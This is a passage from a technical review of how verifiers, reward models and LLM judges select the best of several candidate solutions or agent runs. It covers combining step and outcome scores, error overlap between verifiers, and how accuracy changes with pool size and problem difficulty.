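Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, also score whole runs, using a language model without extra training. The model reads the task and two runs, and grades each run on a scale with G levels. An ordinary judge would report only its most likely grade. This method takes the average over all grades, weighted by their probabilities:

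$$R = \operatorname{mean}_{c,k}\left[\,\sum_{g=1}^{G} v_g\, P_{c,k}(g)\right]$$

Here $P_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability of grade g on criterion c in the k-th evaluation, and $v_g$ is the numerical value of that grade. The mean covers all criteria and repeated evaluations. Suppose a judge gives one run a grade of 5 with probability 0.60 and 4 with probability 0.40, and gives another run the same grades with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Both runs get a 5 from an ordinary judge, but their averages are 4.60 and 4.55.

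For example, two runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both sped up a database query, but only one had properly checked that the output stayed the same. Over 100 evaluations on a five-level scale, the ordinary judge preferred the right run 12 times and scored the two runs equally 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would make it right 56% of the time. Averaging over the probabilities made it right 69% of the time, and a 20-level scale raised this to 77%.

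Over many pairs, accuracy in choosing the successful run rose from 73.1% to 77.5% with a finer scale, and from 74.7% to about 77.5% with 16 evaluations instead of one. A third refinement split correctness into three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. Unlike a PRM, which divides the judgment by step, these criteria divide it by topic.

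To select a run, the method converts score differences into win probabilities and holds a tournament. These are the results in percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier:

| Benchmark | Candidates | Average single run | Selected run | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 runs by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 run each by three models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

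On Terminal-Bench, the gain was about three of 89 tasks, or 38% of the available improvement. On the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, selection beat the best of the three models by only 1.4 points, or seven issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than GPT-5.5, so a verifier can help without being as strong as the solver. But a stronger reasoner helps more. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini supplied only the probabilities, pairwise accuracy from a single evaluation was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own grades.

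### How small are the gaps between candidates?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, applied this method to 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some of the five runs passed and others failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between a task's two highest scores was 0.049, and in 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. The team argues that selection therefore depends on tiny differences.

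The gaps are less alarming than they look. The tournament computes the probability that run i beats run j as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

with R rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Even a perfect score against the worst possible one gives only 0.73, and a difference of 0.2, about four levels on a 20-level scale, gives 0.55. If the 180 scores are averages of these probabilities, as the method implies, the formula itself pushes them towards 0.5. What matters for selection is whether the gaps are large compared with the variation between repeated evaluations. The verifier in this test, gpt-5.6-luna, also does not reveal its probabilities, so it could only write down a grade. The test therefore left out the part of the method that is meant to separate close candidates.

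### Replacing the score with evidence

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, Agent-as-a-Verifier, which runs checks instead of asking for a grade. One language model breaks the agent's run into claims that depend on one another. Another reads only the task and lists the requirements for an acceptable result, so the agent's account cannot influence them. Other models then propose checks, run them in a copy of the finished environment and review the evidence. Each run gets one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", and a secondary measure of how well it met the requirements breaks some ties.

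The system also checks the intermediate claims, but these checks do not affect the ranking. A false claim removes support for the agent's argument without showing that the result is wrong. In the terms used for mathematics, the system is a verifier that examines the steps and then ranks by outcome.

| Selector, choosing from five runs | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written grades (gpt-5.6-luna) | 74 | 24 |
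| LLM-as-a-Verifier, probabilities (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier (gpt-5.6-luna) | 80 | 30 |
| Ceiling | 86 | 36 |

With the same underlying model, selection by running checks solved six more tasks than selection by written grades. It solved only about two more than the version with probabilities, and the scoring rule may account for that lead. A task counts as solved if any top-ranked run passes, even if a failing run ties for first place. Such ties are likely with five verdicts and five runs, but rare with averaged scores. A user would have to choose one of the tied runs and would sometimes choose wrongly.

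The system missed six tasks. In two, it verified a failing run because it checked the result against data that the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it applied a requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check. The system is also slow. Checking a run takes tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to produce one and seconds for each comparison by LLM-as-a-Verifier.

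Benchmark accuracy can understate what such checks achieve. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The program passed the benchmark's tests, but after trying 4,083 inputs the verifier found a matrix for which the program gave a wrong eigenvector. The benchmark counts rejecting this run as an error by the verifier, just as rejecting a flawed solution with the right final answer counts against a PRM in Best-of-N.

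Both systems can also judge steps during a run, which can change what the agent does next. When Kwok and colleagues let their verifier choose each next action from nine proposals, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.8% to 54.3% with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. When Sun and colleagues reported failed checks to an agent as it worked, it completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. Neither team compared step scores with a whole-run score for ranking the same finished runs, so their results do not show whether step scores would improve that selection.

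## When does a step score add something to an outcome score?

A step score improves selection if it separates right from wrong solutions with similar outcome scores. Even an accurate step score may not help, because it may be wrong on the same solutions as the outcome score. In experiments, combining the two usually beat the better single score by one or two points. Most of these experiments also added training data, labels or computation, so the step scores may not explain the whole gain. In one of the more closely matched comparisons, step labels added only 0.2 points to a model trained on outcomes.

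### What a second score has to do

Suppose an ORM scores ten candidate solutions to a problem at 0.8 each, and six of them are correct. A PRM can improve the choice among them only if it tends to score those six above the other four. How well it scores candidates that the ORM already separates makes no difference here.

Signal detection theory, which describes how well a noisy score separates two classes, gives a formula for this. Let $x_1$ be the outcome score and $x_2$ the step scores aggregated into one number. Both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 among the right solutions to a problem, and also among the wrong ones. The separation $d_1$ is the distance between the average $x_1$ of right solutions and that of wrong solutions, and $d_2$ is the same distance for $x_2$. The correlation $r$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is measured within each class. It is high if the ORM and PRM overrate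 the same wrong solutions.

A weighted sum of the two scores has the separation

$$D = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 r w_1 w_2}}$$

This is largest when $w_1$ is proportional to $d_1 - r d_2$ and $w_2$ to $d_2 - r d_1$. Inserting these weights gives the best possible separation d:

$$d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2 r d_1 d_2}{1-r^2} = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r d_1)^2}{1-r^2}$$

If the scores follow Gaussian distributions, then among candidates with the same outcome score, right solutions have a higher step score than wrong ones by $d_2 - r d_1$ on average, and the remaining variance of the step score is $1 - r^2$. The step score adds nothing when $d_2 = r d_1$.

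With one right and one wrong candidate, the difference between their combined scores has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the right one has the higher score with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this probability in percent for an outcome score with $d_1 = 1$. Using the outcome score alone, the probability is 76.0%. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of real verifiers.

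| Correlation r | Equally strong step score ($d_2 = 1$), best weights | Weaker step score ($d_2 = 0.5$), best weights | Weaker step score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| 0.2 | 81.9 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.3 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| 0.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 71.2 |

An equally strong step score adds almost six points at a correlation of 0.2 and just over one point at 0.8. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a medical study that combines test results with linear weights, reports a similar pattern from a simulation, in which the gain shrank as the correlation rose and faded at about 0.7 and above.

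The weaker step score adds nothing to the outcome score at a correlation of 0.5, because its values are those that a noisy copy of the outcome score would have. Such a copy does better than chance on its own but contains no information that the original lacks.

At a correlation of 0.8, the weaker score becomes useful again, but only with a negative weight. It shares much of the outcome score's error and does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so subtracting some of it cancels part of that error. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) proposes this as a reason why the best mix of votes and PRM scores may give the PRM a negative weight, but it tests no PRM, so this remains a hypothesis. In its experiments, signals from the same source as the voting models lost much of their accuracy on queries where a single vote could change the result.

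In the last column, where the scores are added with equal weights, the weaker step score improves the choice only when the correlation is close to zero. Otherwise it lowers accuracy by up to five points. The tank problem from the first section shows how this can happen. Candidate C has the right answer, an ORM score of 0.85 and a lowest step score of 0.20, for a total of 1.05. Candidate D has a wrong answer, an ORM score of 0.55 and a lowest step score of 0.60, for a total of 1.15. Adding the scores therefore selects D, although the ORM score alone would select C. C would rank first only if the ORM score had at least 57% of the weight.

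Two effects can raise the measured r without limiting what the second score can add. Verifiers tend to give lower scores on hard problems, so their scores can correlate strongly over a whole benchmark even if they rank the candidates for each problem differently. Mixing right and wrong solutions also raises the correlation, because any two useful scores are higher for right solutions.

### Equal ability does not mean equal errors

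Two verifiers may each pick the right solution in 76 of 100 pairs. If both fail on the same 24 pairs, combining them will hardly help. If their failures are independent, both fail on only about six pairs, and a good combination can often pick the right solution when only one fails. Neither accuracy figures nor a correlation across models can distinguish these cases. For example, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM and PRM had almost the same Best-of-8 accuracy, but this does not show whether they failed on the same problems.

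An ORM's and a PRM's scores probably overlap considerably, because developers often build both models from the same base model and train them on the same solutions. Monte Carlo step labels also come from final answers, as outcome labels do. Implicit PRMs are the extreme case: their step rewards add up to the model's own outcome score, so the sum contains no information beyond that score.

Published comparisons rarely report how much the errors of an ORM and a PRM overlap on the same candidates. *Theoria* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a verifier that checks reasoning one step at a time and two judges that assess each solution as a whole. All three had similar precision but often erred on different problems. For each pair, the number of problems on which both erred, divided by the number on which at least one erred (the Jaccard index), was between 0.14 and 0.36.

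The paper describes the error sets as largely disjoint, since identical sets would have an index of 1. But the errors overlapped more than they would if the methods failed independently. Precision was about 91%, and two methods that each err independently on 9% of problems would have an index of only about 0.05. The estimate is rough because only 15 problems had an error from any method.

Precision rose by four to five points, to 95–96%, when a solution was accepted only if both the step verifier and one of the judges approved it. However, only 42–47% of the problems then had an accepted answer. This rule is useful if a system can decline to answer, but Best-of-N has to return a solution every time.

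Using a different model family for the second verifier may not reduce shared errors by much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studies how often two language models give the same wrong verdict, reading the verdicts from the models' outputs or from their internal activations. Individual error rates accounted for about half of this false agreement, since two models that each make mistakes will sometimes make the same one by chance. With one method of reading activations, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. False agreement was only about one percentage point lower between families, while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

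A second score may not be useful even if it overlaps little with the first. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares several checks on about 456 runs by AI agents. One check looks for broken rules during a run, so it judges the process. Another is a monitor trained on whether runs succeeded. Both flagged the same run 131 times, close to the 136 expected if they were unrelated. The rule check may still add little to the monitor, even though this low overlap makes it look like an ideal complement.

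However, the rule check was also nearly unrelated to failure. It flagged 77% of failed runs and 71% of successful ones, compared with 70% and 10% for the monitor. In the Gaussian model, these rates correspond to separations of about 0.2 for the rule check and 1.8 for the monitor. If the two are uncorrelated within each class, combining them raises the separation only from 1.81, for the monitor alone, to 1.82. The rule check was therefore little help in predicting the outcome here, though a broken rule may still matter to whoever runs the agent.

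### Adding the two scores at selection

The most direct test comes from *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025). Its verifiers are reasoning models that a prompt turns into judges, without further training. For the outcome score, the judge writes one check of the whole solution and gives a verdict. For the step scores, it writes a separate check of each step, and a formula averages the results. The final score is

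$$s = \alpha\, s_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{process}}$$

with α fixed at 0.5. The table shows the percentage of correct selections from eight candidates, averaged over three generators and seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. A single sample scored 38.2%.

| Judge | Outcome score | Step scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
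| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.1 | 50.3 | 52.0 |

Adding the step scores raised accuracy over the outcome score alone by 1.4 points with the smaller judge and 0.9 with the larger. With two or four candidates, the combination also matched or beat each score alone. Extra training data or a better base model cannot explain the gains, because the same untrained judge produced both scores. A tuned weight is also an unlikely explanation, since the team chose equal weights to avoid overfitting.

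The remaining explanation is extra computation. Solutions averaged about ten steps, so the combined score required roughly eleven written checks per candidate, compared with one for the outcome score. A fair baseline would average eleven outcome verdicts, but the main comparison doesn't include one. On ProcessBench, which tests step-error detection, the smaller judge's F1 rose from 54.5 with one check per solution to 60.9 with a majority vote over eight. Checking each step separately, with similar computation to the vote, gave 64.8. Extra computation therefore explains part of the benefit of step-by-step checking on that test, but not all of it.

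The team suspects that outcome and step judgments complement each other. It reports that step judgments had higher precision and lower recall than outcome judgments, meaning that solutions that passed every step check were more likely to be right, but the checks rejected more right solutions. This could be because the two kinds of judgment make different errors, but a stricter cut-off on the same score would have the same effect without adding information.

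The paper also tests the combined score on economics, engineering and law questions. With eight candidates per question, it did better than ordinary ORMs and PRMs did with 64. The paper reports no separate result for the judge's outcome score in these subjects, so it is unclear whether the step checks helped.

#### Correctness so far and chance of success

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, combine two kinds of judgment in one trained model, BiRM. One output estimates whether the steps so far are correct, and the other estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. The idea comes from A*, a search algorithm that ranks paths by the cost so far plus the estimated cost still to come. BiRM's score is

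$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t)$$

where g aggregates the correctness scores up to step t, h is the estimated chance of success, and β is a weight. For a finished solution, h plays the part of an outcome score. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, labeled the correctness of the steps. The value labels were soft Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step.

Results on PRMBench, a benchmark of step judgments, support combining correctness and value scores. A model trained on correctness found mistakes more accurately in early steps, and one trained on value did so in late steps. This difference makes sense, because the chance of success is hard to estimate at the start and becomes clearer near the answer. BiRM, which combines the two scores, outperformed both models in early and late steps.

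The next table shows selection accuracy in percent, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Gaokao2023 (a set of Chinese exam questions) and over pools of 128, 256 and 512 candidates.

| Base model | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 54.1 |

BiRM beat the PRM by 1.1 to 2.6 points and the ORM by 2.1 to 3.8. All three used the same base models, so a stronger base model does not explain the lead, but their training labels differed. BiRM was trained on a strong model's step judgments and on eight completions at every step, which an ORM does not need.

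A further experiment removes part of this advantage by replacing the Monte Carlo labels with the final outcome, copied to every step, which costs almost nothing extra. With Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 61.8% on MATH-500 with 128 candidates, compared with 62.4% for the full BiRM, 60.3% for the PRM and 59.6% for the ORM. It beat the PRM by 0.8 to 2.7 points across both larger base models, two benchmarks and two pool sizes. Most of the benefit of adding a value estimate therefore did not depend on the expensive Monte Carlo completions. However, the ORM still had no access to DeepSeek-V3's judgments, and an ORM trained on many more solutions for the same money might have closed the gap.

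Chen and colleagues also tested the formula without additional training, by combining scores from ORMs and PRMs that the RLHFlow project had published.

| Training data of the models | Candidates | ORM | PRM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions by DeepSeek | 4 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| Solutions by DeepSeek | 256 | 51.4 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Solutions by Mistral | 4 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| Solutions by Mistral | 256 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 45.4 |

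In the second row, the ORM was more than five points worse than the PRM, yet adding its score raised accuracy by 1.2 points. The ORM must have correctly ranked some pairs of right and wrong candidates that the PRM ranked incorrectly. In the fourth row, where the two were nearly equal, combining them raised accuracy 1.8 points above the better one. Across all eight cases, including pools of 16 and 64, the combined score beat the better single score in seven, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and lost by 0.2 points in the other.

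If someone chooses the formula's weight β by looking at accuracy on the test problems, the combination can never do much worse than the better single score, since one of the available weights nearly reproduces that score. A gain of a few tenths of a point may then come only from a lucky choice of β. Choosing β on separate problems removes this advantage. Running two verifiers also roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring, so combining two ORMs with different training would be a useful comparison.

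#### Steps and whole solutions in finance

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-PRM*, trained a verifier for financial questions that scores both the steps and the whole solution. It ranks candidates by

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t + \zeta\, R_{\text{whole}}$$

where $R_t$ is the score of step t and $R_{\text{whole}}$ is the score of the whole solution. The model started from Qwen3-8B and learned from 3,000 solutions to questions in CFLUE, a Chinese finance benchmark. Step labels combined Monte Carlo estimates, a language model's judgment, and checks against facts taken from expert explanations.

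The label for the whole solution depends on both correctness and coverage of the relevant financial concepts. It adds 1 for a right answer to 1.5 times the share of those concepts that the solution mentions, and it is positive if the total exceeds 1.25. A solution with a right answer therefore passes if it mentions more than a sixth of the concepts, and one with a wrong answer passes if it mentions more than five-sixths. Any benefit from adding the whole-solution score may come from either correctness or coverage.

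The team varied ζ, the weight on the whole-solution score, from 0 to 2, with up to 16 candidates per question. Step scores alone (ζ = 0) were always worse than the best mixture. Accuracy peaked near ζ = 1 and declined gradually above it. This suggests that both scores contributed, because accuracy should not fall at higher weights if the whole-solution score were sufficient. However, the team did not test the whole-solution score alone.

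The influence of each part also depends on how much it varies among the candidates for a question, so a peak near 1 does not mean that the two parts were equally influential. The mean of many step scores usually varies less than a single score for the whole solution. If their standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.20, for example, the whole-solution score would have four times the influence at equal weights. A weight that works for one verifier may therefore fail for another whose scores have a different spread.

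Zhu and colleagues tuned the weight on 1,000 questions from the CFLUE test set, and their main selection test also used 1,000 questions from that set. Fin-PRM beat majority voting by more than 5.1 points with 16 candidates, but some of that lead could come from the choice of weight. The other baselines were Qwen's PRMs for mathematics, which had no training in finance. The comparison didn't include an ORM trained on the same 3,000 solutions. The result is therefore clearer evidence for training a verifier in the right subject than for adding step scores to an outcome score.

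On MATH-500, which tests ordinary mathematics, Fin-PRM performed about as well as the Qwen PRM of similar size. Fin-PRM beat voting with up to eight candidates and roughly matched it with 16.

### Training one model on both kinds of label

A developer can also train one model on both step labels and outcome labels, instead of adding scores after training. Sun and colleagues did this in 2024 with their Outcome & Process Reward Model (OPRM), which learns to score each step, as a PRM does, and to predict whether the final answer is right. With human step labels from PRM800K, it selected solutions better than an ORM or a PRM.

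The OPRM trained on a mixture of the two data sets, so it had more data, and more varied data, than either of the other two models. All three used the same base model, and the main comparison did not depend on a tuned weight between two scores. But the experiment included no ORM trained on as much data as the OPRM, so it cannot separate the value of step labels from the value of more examples.

In a follow-up experiment, Sun and colleagues used automatic step labels from *Math-Shepherd* instead of human ones, and adding outcome-labeled examples brought no significant improvement. They suggest this is because the automatic labels already came from final answers. If the earlier gain had come mainly from having more data, the added examples should have helped here too. The result fits the idea that a second kind of label is useful when it contains information the first lacks, but it isn't conclusive,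 because the two experiments also used different problems and solutions.

#### Linking the steps to the outcome

Mixing labels does not by itself tell a model what a final answer implies about each step. Conditional reward modelling (CRM) connects the two through a formula. For each step, the model estimates the probability $h_t$ that this is the first wrong step, provided that all earlier ones were valid. The probability that the whole solution is valid is then

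$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

The model can learn where the first mistake is from step labels. It can still learn from $S_T$ when it has only an outcome label, because a right answer pushes every $h_t$ down and a wrong answer means at least one should be high. CRM cannot represent a solution that recovers from a mistake, since $S_T$ can only fall as steps are added.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* adds this possibility. Its method, RSP, estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it corrects an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

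$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose the probability of valid reasoning, $p_{t-1}$, is 0.90, and the next step has a break probability of 0.60 and a repair probability of 0.10. The probability of valid reasoning falls to 0.37. If the step after that has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.70, it rises to 0.79. If neither step could repair an error, it would fall to 0.34.

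The final value $p_T$ depends on every step, so training on an outcome label can adjust all the break and repair probabilities. The label has a strong effect on an early step only if the later steps preserve that step's influence. In the trained model, about half the steps passed on less than a tenth of a change in the probability before them.

The team trained RSP from Qwen3-4B on a fifth of PRM800K and on outcome-labeled solutions from another data set, with three outcome-labeled examples for every step-labeled one. They compared several ways of using these two data sources. Best-of-N accuracy below is an average over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 candidate solutions to MATH-500 problems.

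| Method | Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Steps | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| CRM | Steps | 72.1 | – |
| RSP | Steps | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Outcome label copied to every step | Outcomes | 73.9 | 37.6 |
| RSP | Outcomes | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| PRM with pseudo-labels | Both | 66.1 | 2.1 |
| CRM | Both | 73.4 | 46.3 |
| PRM with outcome label on last step | Both | 73.6 | 61.5 |
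| RSP | Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

Adding outcome labels raised CRM's accuracy by 1.3 points and RSP's by 2.4. The methods trained on both step and outcome labels shared a base model and a data mixture, so RSP's one-point lead over CRM probably reflects its design, including repair. Removing repair lowered RSP's accuracy by 0.8 points. The gains from adding outcome labels are harder to interpret, because the models with both kinds of label were also trained on many more solutions.

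A simple outcome-only method, which trains an ORM on unfinished solutions by copying the outcome to every step, reached 73.9%, better than CRM with both kinds of label. RSP's architecture reached 74.2% with outcome labels alone, and human step labels added only 0.2 points, or about one problem in 500. In this experiment, adding outcome labels improved a PRM's selection much more than adding step labels improved an outcome model's.

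The outcome labels were unusually good, so the step labels may have had less to add. The team that made the outcome labels filtered the solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the ORM that did well in earlier selection tests, and kept those it ranked with confidence. The team says this also reduced the number of solutions that reach a right answer despite an uncorrected mistake. The outcome-only models therefore benefited indirectly from a much larger verifier. Ordinary answer checking would give noisier labels, and human step labels might then add more.

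The poor result with pseudo-labels is not evidence against combining the two sources. In that method, the model labeled the steps of outcome-labeled solutions itself. From the start of training, any step prediction it made with at least 90% confidence became a training label, so an untrained model's confident mistakes could reinforce themselves. The F1 of 2.1 suggests that the trained model almost always gave the same verdict. For two generators, its selections were exactly as accurate as a single sample, and for two more they were only 0.2 points better.

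Step labels mattered far more for finding mistakes than for selecting answers. Adding them to RSP's outcome labels raised ProcessBench F1 from 56.2 to 65.8 but barely changed selection accuracy. Stopping the outcome labels from adjusting earlier steps lowered F1 by 4.0 points and selection accuracy by 0.5.

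## How does the gain depend on the number of samples, the difficulty and the cost?

A verifier gains most over majority voting when the majority answer is often wrong but at least one candidate is right. Easy problems leave little to gain, and the hardest often have no right candidate to choose. Drawing more candidates increases the possible gain, but verifiers achieve a shrinking share of it, and some choose worse from a larger pool. A small verifier that outputs scores directly takes almost no compute to run. Very large verifiers and those that write out their checks use so much compute that it may be better spent on more solutions or a stronger generator.

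### How much room is there above the vote?

Headroom is pass@N minus the accuracy of majority voting. A verifier captures this share of it:

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\text{selection accuracy} - \text{majority voting}}{\text{pass@}N - \text{majority voting}}$$

In the Qwen team's Best-of-8 test, the headroom was 8.5 points (74.7 − 66.2). The 72-billion-parameter PRM of Zhang and colleagues scored 69.3%, a gain of 36% of the headroom. Their ORM of the same size scored 68.9% (32%), and their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6% (16%).

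No verifier should be expected to reach pass@N, because pass@N also counts lucky guesses. On ten-option questions like those in MMLU-Pro, random guessing would have a pass@16 of 81%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of problems the model produced the right answer at least once, but a wrong answer appeared more often and won the vote.

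Zhang and colleagues also tested their verifiers with 64 candidates. The three benchmarks in both tests are Minerva Math, GaoKao 2023 and OlympiadBench. The averages below are in percent, with the share of headroom captured in brackets.

| | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| Pass@N | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| 72B PRM | 56.1 (33%) | 57.1 (21%) |
| 72B ORM | 55.9 (30%) | 56.4 (17%) |
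| 7B PRM | 54.9 (21%) | 53.7 (3%) |

The headroom nearly doubled, from 10.4 to 19.1 points, but the large verifiers' lead over the vote hardly grew, and the small PRM lost most of its lead. The vote's accuracy on Minerva Math fell from 41.2% to 34.6%, an unusually large drop for a change in sample size, so the two runs may have differed in more than N.

### Why can more candidates make selection worse?

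A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that score highly. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that their verifier's accuracy on GSM8K rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, a problem known as over-optimization of the verifier's score. In the 2024 tests by Brown and colleagues, the gains from voting and reward-model selection leveled off at around 100 samples.

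Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives formulas for two kinds of selector. Suppose a share p of solutions is right, and a verifier accepts right solutions with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If the system returns a random accepted solution, and none when the verifier rejects them all, its chance of being right is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

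The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. More samples never lower this selector's accuracy, but they cannot raise it above that share, which is 66% when p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They conclude that accepting wrong solutions limits accuracy, while rejecting right ones only slows progress. But if the verifier accepts any wrong solutions, rejecting right ones also lowers the accuracy ceiling. In the example above, halving τ to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 66% to 49%.

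Best-of-N can get worse as N grows. Iyengar groups the scores into bins and obtains

$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) c_b$$

where $R_b$ is the share of solutions that score in bin b or lower, and $c_b$ is the share of solutions in bin b that are right. The bracket is the probability that the best of N scores falls in bin b. Consider an invented verifier with three possible scores:

| Score | Share of all solutions | Right solutions among them |
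|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | none |
| 0.80 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 17% |

Accuracy is 40% for one random solution, 68% for Best-of-8, 39% for Best-of-64 and 6% for Best-of-256. It falls at large pool sizes because a large pool almost always contains one of the rare wrong solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Score-weighted voting would hardly be affected, since these solutions make up 1% of the votes.

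Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this difference in practice in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter ORM and used it to choose from 32 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
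| None (one sample) | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Best-of-32 did worse than plain voting on three of the four benchmarks, but weighting the votes by the same scores did better than plain voting on all four. As the team raised N to 128 on AIME, Best-of-N performance leveled off and then fell, while weighted voting stayed better than plain voting.

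The shape of the curve also depends on the task. Iyengar analyzed published scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. Choosing the top-scoring solution from 4 to 64 candidates gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from choosing among the solutions that a single language-model judge accepted.

### Do step scores hold up better in large pools?

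Some evidence suggests that PRMs gain more than ORMs from additional samples. In the OpenAI experiment on MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM widened as N grew. In the BiRM experiments, going from 4 to 256 candidates helped each RLHFlow PRM more than the matching ORM. But with 64 candidates, the Qwen team's ORM had the highest accuracy of all the team's verifiers, so the advantage isn't general.

Accuracy with PRM selection also levels off as the number of candidates grows. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 87.6%, 87.4% and 87.2% on MATH-500 with 64, 128 and 256 candidates, using a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The drop is two problems out of 500, so these results show a plateau rather than a decline. The set-up combined last-step scores with majority voting, which may have protected it from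 the worst errors.

If a solution contains a single wrong step, a PRM only has to overrate that step for the whole solution to look sound. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 69% of the wrong steps on PRMBench. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26%, but it also rejected almost half of the correct steps.

Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct although only 14.2% of the solutions are, so a PRM can do well in training by favoring "correct". Their method, PRISM, instead trains on pairs of next steps that follow the same unfinished solution, one correct and one not. With scores $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$, the loss is

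$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r^{+} - r^{-}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model cannot reduce it by scoring everything high. PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. That is a large improvement, but the PRM still accepted nearly half.

### Easy, moderate and hard problems

A simple model shows why headroom is greatest at moderate difficulty. Suppose the generator writes eight solutions and all the wrong ones give the same answer, which is the worst case for voting. A coin toss breaks ties.

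| Chance that one solution is right | Pass@8 | Majority vote | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 99.6 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| 30% | 94.2 | 12.6 | 81.6 |
| 10% | 57.0 | 0.3 | 56.7 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.0 | 7.7 |

If the wrong solutions disagree with one another, voting does better, and the greatest room for improvement over voting shifts to harder problems. Most problems are easy for strong solvers, which helps explain why an external PRM only matched voting on solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

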